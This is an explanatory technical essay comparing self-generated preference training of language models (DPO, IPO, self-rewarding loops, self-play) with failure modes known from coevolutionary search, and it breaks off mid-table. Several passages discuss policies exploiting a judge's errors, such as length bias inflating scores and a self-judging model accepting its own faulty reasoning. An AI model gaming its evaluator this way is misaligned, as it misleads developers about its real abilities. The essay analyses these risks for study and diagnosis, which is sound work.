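# Failure modes of self-generated preference training, seen through coevolution research

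## How a model trains on its own preferences, and what coevolution is

Self-generated preference training improves a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a judge ranks the answers, and the rankings become training data for the next version of the model. No human labels the new answers, and the judge is often the same model that wrote them. The method is attractive because older methods depend on human comparisons, whose number and quality limit how far training can go.

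In computer science, coevolution is a family of search methods that score a candidate solution by how it performs against other things that are also changing, such as opponents or test problems. Researchers in evolutionary computation have built such systems since about 1990 and have described in some detail how these systems fail. Their experience may be useful here because a model that trains on its own preferences also improves against a standard that it partly creates.

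### One round of training

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." It samples four answers, which differ because sampling picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. Because its scores vary from one reading to the next, it scores every answer three times, and the three scores are averaged. If the averages are 3.0, 4.3, 4.0 and 2.7, the second answer is labelled "chosen" and the fourth "rejected". Together with the prompt, these two answers form a *preference pair*, and the other two are discarded. If all four answers had tied, the prompt would have produced no pair. After some thousands of pairs have been collected, training adjusts the model so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones, and the adjusted model then answers the next batch of prompts. Repeating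 these rounds without fresh human labels creates a *self-generated preference loop*.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It defines a probability distribution over answers, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *judge*, or evaluator, ranks the answers. It can be a separate model that never changes, a model that developers retrain along the way, or the policy itself under a different instruction. Training also needs a *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, usually from the start of the round. The further the policy drifts from the reference model, the more training penalizes it.

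How do the pairs change the policy? Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, first fits a reward model to human comparisons, freezes it, and then trains the policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

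$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all pairs in the training data. The ratio $R(y)$ is above 1 if the policy gives answer $y$ more probability than the reference model does, and below 1 if it gives less. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. When $\beta$ is small, the policy has to move far from the reference before the loss falls by much.

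At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2)$, about 0.139, and the loss drops to about 0.626.

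Two features of the formula matter for later failures. First, it leaves out the judge's marks, so a pair marked 4.3 against 2.7 has the same weight as one marked 4.3 against 4.0, and so does a pair with its labels reversed. Second, the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

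### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with the policy as its own judge. The year before, Xu and colleagues had trained a model with the same iterative scheme but a fixed external reward model. The objection to a fixed judge was that it cannot improve as the policy does. If judging is just another instruction-following task, a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging, and so give itself better training data each time.

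Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. Its scores are outdated, but the experiment's design is still instructive. The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. It consisted of 3,200 examples of good answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of evaluation, in which the model reads an answer, justifies a verdict and gives a mark out of five. Open Assistant has rankings but no written verdicts, so a first fine-tuned version of the model generated them, and the researchers kept those whose marks matched the order of the human rankings.

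Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both seed sets produced model $M_1$. $M_1$ then wrote and scored four answers per prompt, as in the round above, and DPO on 3,964 pairs of its best and worst answers produced $M_2$. $M_2$ did the same, and the resulting 6,942 pairs were used to train $M_3$. The first of the paper's three iterations is the supervised step, so the evidence on self-generated preferences covers two rounds.

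| Measure | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Multi-turn questions, marked out of 10 by GPT-4 (MT-Bench) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| The maths, code and reasoning part of MT-Bench | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with human rankings on pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
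| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

Answer quality clearly rose by the measure the researchers cared about. In direct comparisons, $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, while $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The rest were ties.

Training on self-generated preferences improved the model's judging, but by less than the human-ranked seed data did. Before any training on evaluation examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The seed data raised this by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-generated preferences added 3.0 more. One of the five measures of judging fell between $M_2$ and $M_3$, as the share of top-marked answers that humans had ranked first went from 44.3% to 43.2%. The wording of the judge's prompt mattered far more than the loop.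 The 65.1% figure comes from the prompt that Yuan and colleagues settled on, which adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. With another five-point prompt from earlier work, the same early model agreed with humans on only 26.6% of pairs.

The table also shows signs of trouble. Answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges are known to favour long answers, so length may explain some of the rise on AlpacaEval, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. A blind human check gave results in the same direction as GPT-4's, but it covered only 50 prompts and the annotators were the paper's own authors. Scores on school mathematics and factual questions fell slightly in both rounds, which the researchers attribute to seed prompts that had little to do with those skills. Still, one would expect this pattern if a model were improving only at what its judge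 rewards.

The training loop also relied on models outside it. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. During DPO training, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare its answers with those of the previous checkpoint, so they could decide when to stop. Because every round had this independent check, the results don't show what would happen over two rounds without it, let alone twenty.

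### Coevolutionary search

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a *fitness*, a number for how good it is. The better candidates reproduce, with random changes (mutation) and mixing of parts from two parents (recombination), and the cycle repeats. This requires a fitness function, which nobody can write down for many problems. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on how coevolving systems fail, gives the example of tennis ability, which is hard to define as a formula, although it is easy to find out which of two players wins a match.

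Coevolutionary algorithms make do with the match. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* defines them by this feature: they are for problems where no evaluation function is present or known, and they select on the combined outcomes of interactions among evolving entities. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, put the idea formally. There is a set $S$ of *candidates*, a set $T$ of *tests*, and an interaction function $G(s,t)$, which equals 1 if candidate $s$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. In their set-up a candidate's fitness is the number of current tests that it passes, and a test's fitness is the number of current candidates that fail it:

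$$f(s) = \sum_{t \in T} G(s,t), \qquad f(t) = \sum_{s \in S} \bigl(1 - G(s,t)\bigr)$$

Neither number can be interpreted on its own. A candidate that passes 15 of 20 tests today may pass 5 of 20 tomorrow because the tests have changed, even if the candidate hasn't. Researchers must also choose a *solution concept*, which defines what counts as a solution to the whole problem. It might be the best average result or something stricter.

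A test can be anything that a candidate has to face. In a system with one population the individuals test one another, as when programs learn backgammon by playing against themselves. In a system with two populations, one side holds the candidates and the other the tests, and the literature often calls them *hosts* and *parasites*, since each side does well at the expense of the other. (There is a cooperative kind as well, where the individuals are parts of a solution and share in its success. The failures below come mainly from the competitive kind.)

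Researchers hope coevolution will produce an arms race. Cartlidge gives the example of robot foxes that chase robot rabbits. Faster rabbits favour faster foxes, which favour rabbits that dodge, and in a rich enough world this escalation could continue indefinitely. Changing opponents can also keep a population from getting stuck. In an ordinary search, a population tends to settle on a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change can improve, though better ones exist elsewhere. A coevolving population can't stay there if its opponents learn to beat that solution.

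### Hillis's sorting networks

The work that brought coevolution to the attention of computer scientists was on sorting networks, a problem with a long competitive history. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of steps called exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The goal is to use as few exchanges as possible. The best known network for 16 inputs had 65 exchanges in 1962 and 63 in 1964. In 1969 the record fell to 62, and then to 60 with a network by M. W. Green.

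Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, first tried ordinary evolution. A parallel computer held 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each network mated with those nearby. All the networks began with the same 32 exchanges, as most of the best known networks do, and their remaining exchanges were random. For up to 5,000 generations, the program tested each network on a random sample of inputs, scored it by the share it sorted correctly, and let the better half reproduce. The best resulting network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 method.

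Hillis saw two causes. The first was local optima. A few decent designs spread over the grid, each occupying its own region, and progress stopped. The second was wasted testing. After the first few generations, almost every network sorted almost every sample input correctly, so the tests hardly separated good networks from bad ones. No fixed set of harder inputs would have helped for long, because which inputs are hard depends on which networks have evolved.

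So Hillis let the inputs evolve too. A parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs on a square of the same grid, and its score was the number of those inputs that the network on that square failed to sort. Parasites that exposed a flaw multiplied, so a flawed design became a target once it was common, which kept any one imperfect design from taking over. Runs with fixed tests got stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

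This result is striking, but the evidence for it is thin. Hillis reports only the best network from each method, without averages over repeated runs, and calls the findings preliminary. Evolving the tests also reduced the computation needed for each generation, because a few targeted inputs replaced a large sample, and this allowed longer runs. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the arms race and how much from the extra time.

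Hillis could also test a network completely, which most researchers in the field cannot do with what they evolve. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so testing a 16-input network on all $2^{16}$, or 65,536, such sequences shows whether it works. According to Cartlidge, Hillis ran this full test on the best network of each generation, so he could measure real progress separately from success against the current parasites.

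### The documented failures

Where no such check exists, a system may look healthy while it gets nowhere. These are the failures that the literature describes:

- Disengagement, or loss of gradient: one side gets so far ahead that all candidates receive the same score, and selection turns into random drift.
- Overspecialisation, or focusing: candidates improve at what the current tests reward, while their other abilities stagnate or decline.
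- Forgetting: an ability disappears once no current opponent punishes its absence, which is why many systems keep an archive of past opponents.
- Cycling: the population returns to strategies that it had already left behind, often because superiority is *intransitive* (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A).
- Mediocre stable states: the two sides settle into an arrangement that suits both, although better solutions exist. In Cartlidge's example, chess players who all throw their games as black each win half the time and never learn to play.

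### The numbers game

In a real problem it is difficult to tell which of these has happened, or whether the problem was just hard. To make this easier to tell, Watson and Pollack used very simple players in their 2001 paper, *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. Each player is a number or a short list of numbers, and the aim is to make the numbers large. The algorithm is given only the results of contests between players, but the experimenter can also look at the numbers and compare how well a player appears to be doing with how good it is. Changing the rule for comparing players changes which failure appears, and later researchers added their own rules.

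| Variant | Rule | What it serves to study |
|---|---|---|
| One number | The larger number wins. | Disengagement |
| Sum | The player whose numbers add up to more wins. | A well-behaved case, for contrast |
| Intransitive | The players compare only the coordinate on which they are closest, and the larger value wins. | Cycling |
| Focusing | A player beats another if it is larger on at least one coordinate. | Overspecialisation |
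| Compare-on-one | The test's own largest coordinate decides, and the candidate passes if it is at least as large there. | Overspecialisation |

An ordinary algorithm could easily solve the one-number game by using the number itself as fitness. In Cartlidge's version, a player is a string of 100 bits, its number is the count of 1s, and its fitness is its record against five opponents drawn at random from the other population. If a player with 40 ones meets opponents with 35, 38, 39, 41 and 42, it wins three of five matches. A rival with 37 ones would win only one, so selection can favour the first player. If the opponents all have more than 60 ones, both players lose every match and get the same fitness. A draw earns nothing under Watson and Pollack's plain rule, but it earns half a point in Cartlidge's version and in *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), a later study of disengagement. Cartlidge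 and the 2021 study also run the game with mutations that favour 1s more strongly in one population than in the other, which gives that population a lasting advantage.

When players have two coordinates, there is more than one way to decide which is better. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals compare the sum, intransitive and focusing rules. The sum rule is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The intransitive rule compares two players on the coordinate where they are closest. It allows cycles, even though a player that is larger on both coordinates always wins, which gives a clear direction of improvement. For example, (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) because they are closest on the first coordinate, where 0 is more than −1. (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) because they are closest on the second coordinate, where 2 is more than 1. But (2, 1) beats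 (0, 0) on both coordinates. A population can therefore beat its current opponent at every step and be back where it began after three steps.

Under Bucci's focusing rule, two players can beat each other. For example, (5, 1) and (1, 5) both win, each on its stronger coordinate. Compare-on-one, which Jaśkowski and Krawiec credit to de Jong and Pollack (2004) and use as a benchmark, goes further by comparing a candidate with a test only on the test's largest coordinate. Against the test (2, 7), the candidate (9, 6) fails because 6 is less than 7, while (0, 8) passes. If at some point all the tests are largest on their second coordinate, the first stops affecting anyone's score, and candidates can lose it altogether while still appearing to improve. Real progress in this game is usually measured by a candidate's smallest coordinate, which represents its weakest skill, but the algorithm has no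 access to this measure.

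## Which training loops are coevolution, and where the comparison fails

The case for applying coevolution research to preference training rests on three claims:

1. Coevolutionary searches fail in their characteristic ways because they evaluate each candidate against other things that are changing.
2. Self-generated preference loops evaluate answers in the same way.
3. The remaining differences between an evolving population and a language model in training do not prevent these failures.

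If all three claims were true, developers could expect the known failures and borrow the known remedies. *Coevolutionary Principles* defines coevolution by how a search evaluates candidates and doesn't mention mutation or breeding, so the claim about causes at least fits its definition. Whether preference loops evaluate answers this way depends on the judge, and in one common design they don't.

### Four kinds of loop

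To check whether a training loop involves coevolution, one can take a fixed set of answers from the first round and rank them again in the fifth, using the loop's current evaluation. If the ranking cannot have changed, apart from noise, nothing in the loop is coevolving.

Loops with *fixed scoring* fail this check. A frozen judge scores each answer separately, as the external reward model did in the 2023 work by Xu and colleagues, so an answer that scores 4.3 in the first round still scores 4.3 in the fifth, whatever else the policy now writes. This is ordinary search with an imperfect objective. The policy can still exploit errors in the scores or collapse onto a few answers, and the sampled answers can all tie. But intransitive preferences can't make the policy cycle, because the scores put all answers in a single order.

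With *fixed comparison*, the frozen judge compares two of the policy's answers at a time and picks one. An answer's value is its win rate against the policy's other answers, so it changes as the policy changes, even though the judge doesn't. The loop is a game with one population, like backgammon programs that learn by playing themselves. It can therefore forget abilities, and it can cycle if the judge's preferences are intransitive. But if the judge's choices follow from one hidden score per answer, the ranking doesn't change and the loop behaves much like fixed scoring.

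In a loop with a *changing judge*, the judge is either the policy itself, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, or a model that developers retrain on the policy's output. Predator and prey robots are a poor model for this arrangement, because the judge gains nothing when an answer fails, so nothing pushes it to become stricter. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the self-generated rounds don't reward good judging, and the judge changes only because it shares its weights with the policy. The arrangement most resembles cooperative coevolution, and the main danger is that it settles into a mediocre stable state. If the model writes a faulty proof and then, as judge, accepts the same faulty step, no preference pair will record the mistake.

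A loop with a *problem-writer and a solver* resembles the coevolution of hosts and parasites. One model, or one role of a model, sets problems for the other, and the problems become harder as the solver improves. All the failures of competitive coevolution can occur here, especially disengagement if the problems become much too hard or too easy.

| Loop | What changes besides the policy | Nearest relative | Failures to watch for |
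|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring | Nothing | Ordinary search | Exploited scoring errors, ties, collapse |
| Fixed comparison | The rival answers | A one-population game | The same, plus cycling and forgetting |
| Changing judge | The standard of judgement | Cooperative coevolution | Mediocre stable states, ties from lenient marking |
| Problem-writer and solver | The problems | Hosts and parasites | Disengagement, overspecialisation, forgetting, cycling |

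A real system can combine a parasite with a changing judge. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of weights to write questions about long documents, answer them, and check the answers. The questioner is a restrained parasite. Hillis's parasites scored best when the network failed every input, but this questioner gets its highest reward, 1, when four of the solver's eight attempts succeed. The reward falls to about 0.32 at two successes, about 0.08 at seven, and zero at none or all eight. The checker is the changing judge. It gives eight verdicts on each answer and is rewarded for each one that matches the majority.

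A reward for agreeing with oneself could make a judge more confident without making it more accurate. Yang and colleagues limit this risk with a rule that checks whether the solver's text contains the reference answer. When they choose verdicts for training, they keep the cases where the majority verdict matches the rule's result and only a sample of the others. The rule is only partly independent, because the model itself wrote the reference answer. With this system, three base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gained 13.9, 14.4 and 9.1 points on average across six tests of long-document reading.

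*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) directly compares shared and opposed interests. Two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiated over a few books, hats and balls, which each copy valued differently. A player's reward was its own score plus $\lambda$ times the other's. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 made the game cooperative, 0 made it semi-competitive, and −1 made it strictly competitive. After each round of 500 games, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its above-average dialogues, for up to ten rounds.

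Average scores rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive one. With human partners, they rose from 4.6 to 11.6 and from 0.8 to 4.9, respectively. In the strictly competitive game, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but not at playing GPT-4. That failure is weak evidence, since fully rational players whose interests are exactly opposed gain nothing by talking. The cooperative game also shows that partners can adapt to each other in ways that don't carry over to others. After training, 89.6% of the games between copies ended in a deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other, compared with 38.0% of the games with humans, although Liao and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to human error. All scores were set by the rules of the game, so this experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a lenient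 judge.

### What counts as a solution

Suppose a loop runs without any of these failures. What has it found? That depends on the solution concept, and Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, argue that designers should choose one before anything else. Three are common:

- The *highest expected result* belongs to the candidate that does best on average against a randomly drawn test.
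- A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may be a random mixture of answers. When two policies compete for a judge's preference, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.
- The *Pareto-optimal set* treats every test as a separate goal. One candidate *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The set contains every candidate that no other dominates.

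These can select different answers even when there are only three to choose from. In this invented example, each row gives an answer's chance of beating the answer in each column:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

B has the highest expected result because it nearly always beats C. The Nash equilibrium is to always give answer A, because A narrowly beats each of the others. An answer that beats every other head to head is called a *Condorcet winner*. The Pareto-optimal set is A and B, because A does better than B against A and B, B does better than A against C, and both dominate C.

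The right choice among the three depends on the purpose. B is sensible if the policy's answers will be compared with a wide range of others, many of them poor. A is safer against a strong rival. The whole Pareto-optimal set is better for keeping several good styles of answer, but a single ranking can't represent it.

### What the common losses aim for

Nobody usually states the solution concept of a preference loss, so it has to be worked out from the mathematics. The easiest case is identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write its aim for a single prompt as

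$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\bigl[P(y \succ y')\bigr] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

(with $\tau$ in place of their $1/\beta$). Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the compared answers come. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. IPO therefore pursues the highest expected result against the answers that happen to be in the data, with a pull towards the reference. The solution is

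$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,w(y)/\tau}$$

where $w(y)$ is the answer's win rate against $\mu$.

DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback reach a similar result by a different method. Both assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof that such scores, fitted to unlimited comparisons, rank answers by their *Borda count*, the sum of their win rates against all the others. In the example, B gets 1.40, A gets 1.10 and C gets 0.50. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) draws the same conclusion for reinforcement learning without a reference model, and describes DPO as adding a pull towards the reference model. Borda counting favours answers that few people dislike, which may be why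 trained models can seem like a "safe average", as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests.

This does not matter if preferences come from one score per answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the best average answer and the Nash equilibrium then coincide. They can differ when no such scores exist, as in the table above. The theorems also assume random pairs, whereas Yuan and colleagues paired the best of four answers with the worst, so the theorems describe that loop only roughly.

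The choice of opponents matters more. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every case. But whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some distribution makes IPO rank it first, and that distribution can be one that favours better answers. A loop that samples from its own improving policy may produce such a distribution without anyone designing it.

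In the example, all three answers start out equally likely and $\tau = 0.1$. After one round, the policy gives B 71% of the time, A 26% and C 4%. B had a higher win rate than A only because of C, and it keeps that lead only while C makes up more than a ninth of the samples. A therefore has the higher win rate in the second round, and if each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, A is the most likely answer after four rounds. If the opponents had stayed as they were at the start, every further round would have favoured B. Changing opponents helped here, as they helped Hillis's sorting networks.

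But further rounds of the same feedback would leave the policy giving almost only A. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that when updates are large and most samples come from the current policy, the loop can oscillate if preferences are cyclic and collapse if they are strongly ordered. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

### One model instead of a population

The IPO solution suggests that a language model's possible answers can play the part of the population in a coevolutionary algorithm, even though the model has one set of weights rather than separate individuals. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate, much as selection changes the share of each type in a population.

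The likeness is exact only if the model stores the probability of each answer separately. A real model computes them all from the same weights, so making one answer likelier also shifts others, including answers to unrelated prompts. A population doesn't have these side effects, but it does have copying errors, which some of the theory covers. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) uses a formal model in which selection makes exact copies of individuals and mutation then alters them. If mutation is too strong, the algorithm cannot reliably keep an equilibrium it has already found. Preference training copies nothing, so it's hard to see what would correspond to this limit on mutation.

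Training also differs from evolution in moving by gradient steps, small adjustments of the weights that reduce the loss, and this difference could be more serious. *Co-optimization* (Service, 2008) tested something close to it by keeping the coevolutionary evaluation and replacing evolution with other search methods. In one version, each of 40 individuals was a separate hill-climber that could be replaced only by a slightly altered copy of itself. In another, the 40 individuals and their altered copies competed for the same 40 places. Over 60 runs of the compare-on-one numbers game, the separate hill-climbers did best. The pooled version did no better than ordinary coevolution, and both became specialised on a single coordinate.

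The difference was just as clear when the two sides started far apart, with one side's numbers between 50 and 60 and the other's between 190 and 200. Ordinary coevolution and the pooled version drifted at random throughout most runs. The separate climbers recovered, because a single individual that became competitive could continue on its own.

So evaluation against changing opponents is only part of the cause, and competition for places within a population is another. Preference training has no such places, which weakens the comparison but doesn't show that language models are safe. The climbers did well partly because there were 40 of them, spread across the space of possible solutions, whereas a training run has one policy. They also lost some of their advantage when each chose the best of ten altered copies instead of considering one, because the greedier search removed chance moves and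 pushed them towards a single coordinate. A gradient computed from thousands of preference pairs is presumably closer to the greedier search.

Most coevolutionary algorithms have no counterpart to the reference model. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move in total. In the example with A, B and C, if the opponents were also fixed, the policy would stop at 71% for B. But most self-generated loops replace the reference after every round, so it limits only the size of each step. Even in a game with a fixed reference, whether the latest policy settles depends on the algorithm. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), online IPO reaches equilibrium only on average over the rounds while its latest policy keeps cycling, but the latest policy of Nash-MD settles.

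A last difference is that coevolution usually begins with random individuals, while a language model begins with broad knowledge. In the negotiation experiments, the model's initial ability determined whether self-play worked at all. GPT-3.5 at first reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, but that was enough to learn from, while two open models scored above zero too rarely to get past the first round. Much of what GPT-3.5 then learned was to follow the rules. The share of its cooperative games with errors fell from 56% to under 1%, and Liao and colleagues saw no sign of new negotiating strategy. When they first fine-tuned the model on good example games, self-play added far less, and scores with human partners were falling by the third round of self-play. This looks more like drawing out an ability the model nearly had than like an arms race.

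### Is it only overoptimisation under another name?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask what the comparison adds, since machine learning already explains these failures with Goodhart's law. A judge is an imperfect stand-in, or *proxy*, for what people want, and the harder a system optimises a proxy, the less the proxy reflects what people want. The law applies to both frozen and changing judges and doesn't depend on coevolution research, so the sceptic may see "overspecialisation" as just a biological word for exploiting a bad measure.

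Good evidence supports this objection. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) studied a method that samples a set of answers and computes the exact Nash equilibrium among them according to an imperfect judge. Because the method solves this game exactly, cycling and forgetting can't cause any remaining error. The solution can still fall short of the true equilibrium by an amount proportional to the judge's error times a measure of how thinly the samples cover the possible answers. They prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

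Coevolution theory is also weak on the problem Goodhart's law describes, which is optimizing against a flawed measure. Its most encouraging theorem comes from de Jong and Pollack. *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* defines a set of tests as *complete* if it reveals every difference between the current candidates that any test could reveal. It proves that dominance on such a set ranks candidates exactly as their true qualities would, and that at most $n^2$ tests are enough for $n$ candidates. But the theorem assumes that a better quality always shows up on some test, and that no test shows an improvement where there is none. A judge that prefers long answers breaks the second condition, and adding more comparisons from the same judge won't fix that.

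But relabelling doesn't account for every failure, because coevolution can go wrong even when every test result is correct, as it does in the compare-on-one game. Yo and de Jong measured this effect on a small problem in which evolved rules had to decide whether most of nine cells were on or off. There are only 512 possible tests, so they could correlate candidates' scores on the 64 current tests with their scores on all 512. In individual runs the correlation was sometimes negative, which means that the better candidates tended to get lower scores on the current tests. The results were all correct, but the current tests were a misleading selection.

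The two accounts therefore make different predictions. Goodhart's law predicts damage that grows with the judge's error and with the amount of optimisation, even in a loop with fixed scoring, where coevolution theory adds no predictions. Coevolution theory predicts effects that a better judge would not prevent: two runs with the same judge can end differently because they met different opponents or problems, abilities can disappear and return, and learning can stop because one side is too strong.

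### Self-play as imitation

A rival account comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They begin with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method that uses DPO's loss on pairs in which the chosen answer comes from a human-written data set and the rejected one from the model. They describe it as a contest between a reward function $r$, which tries to tell the two sources apart, and a policy $\pi$, which tries to make that impossible:

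$$\max_{r}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert being imitated. The ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's determines the reward, so there is no separate reward model. On this account, once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, the model has nothing left to learn, so self-play can't take it beyond the expert.

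Li and colleagues extend the idea to loops that use a judge, including repeated DPO. In one of these methods, the policy imitates an improved version of itself. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons gets a weight of 0.7 as an example to imitate and 0.3 as an example to avoid.

Li and colleagues' method has a weaker ceiling than SPIN, whose target is a fixed set of human answers. Their target is a reweighting of the policy's own answers, and it changes every round. Any limit must come from the judge and from what the policy can write, and the theory doesn't specify where that limit lies. The convergence proof also concerns the average of all the policies and rewards over the rounds, whereas developers use the last policy, and it assumes that the model can represent both the ideal policy and the ideal reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

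Unlike coevolution theory, the imitation account predicts that the stability of training depends on the exact form of the loss, and in particular on whether the implied reward has an upper bound. Under SPIN, where the reward has no upper bound, gradient size began near $10^4$ and fell to about $10^{-4}$. With a bounded version, it stayed between about 10 and 100. The bounded version also did slightly better on most tests. On a set of school science questions, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 57.1% after three rounds, against 55.1% with SPIN, though three rounds are too few to show whether performance would level off.

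Imitation theory and coevolution theory both predict that learning will slow down when the judge can no longer separate the two answers in a pair. In imitation theory, the slowdown means that the policy has reached its target, but in coevolution theory it may mean that the loop has disengaged and that harder tests could restart learning. SPELL's questioner is meant to supply such tests, whereas none of the methods that Li and colleagues analyse writes its own problems.

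A developer can tell the three accounts apart by running the same loop twice on a task with checkable answers, once with a model as judge and once with a checker that is always right. If the failures disappear with the checker, Goodhart's law is enough to explain them. If performance levels off and new, harder problems don't raise it, that supports a ceiling. If the policy still loses abilities it had in earlier rounds, or stalls until the problems change, the cause is what it was tested against, and coevolution research can help.

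## Beating earlier versions, improving in general, and archives of past opponents

To find out whether a policy has lost abilities, a developer has to test it against more than its latest opponent. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, $M_2$ and $M_3$ each easily beat the version before it, but a model can do that in every round and finish no better than it started.

### Three kinds of progress

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a thesis on progress in artificial evolution, argues that researchers had used the word "progress" for three different things. In each case one compares a new individual with its ancestors, but against a different set of opponents:

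- *Local progress* means that it does better than its ancestors against current opponents.
- *Historical progress* means that it does better against all the opponents met so far.
- *Global progress* means that it does better against all possible opponents.

Let $\bar{G}(s,T)$ be the average result of candidate $s$ on a set of tests $T$. A new candidate $s'$ has made progress over $s$, relative to $T$, if

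$$\bar{G}(s',T) > \bar{G}(s,T)$$

The three kinds of progress differ only in what $T$ contains: the current tests, every test so far, or every possible test. Other solution concepts would need a different comparison. Selection acts on results against current opponents, so it directly produces only local progress, and any broader progress needs another cause. People usually want global progress, but nobody can measure it completely because that would require testing against every possible opponent.

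In this invented example, a model goes through three rounds of training. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the model in the row beats the model in the column. The last column is the row model's average win rate against five models from outside the loop.

| | Against $M_1$ | Against $M_2$ | Against $M_3$ | Against $M_4$ | Against outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 50 | 40 | 45 | 58 | 50 |
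| $M_2$ | 60 | 50 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
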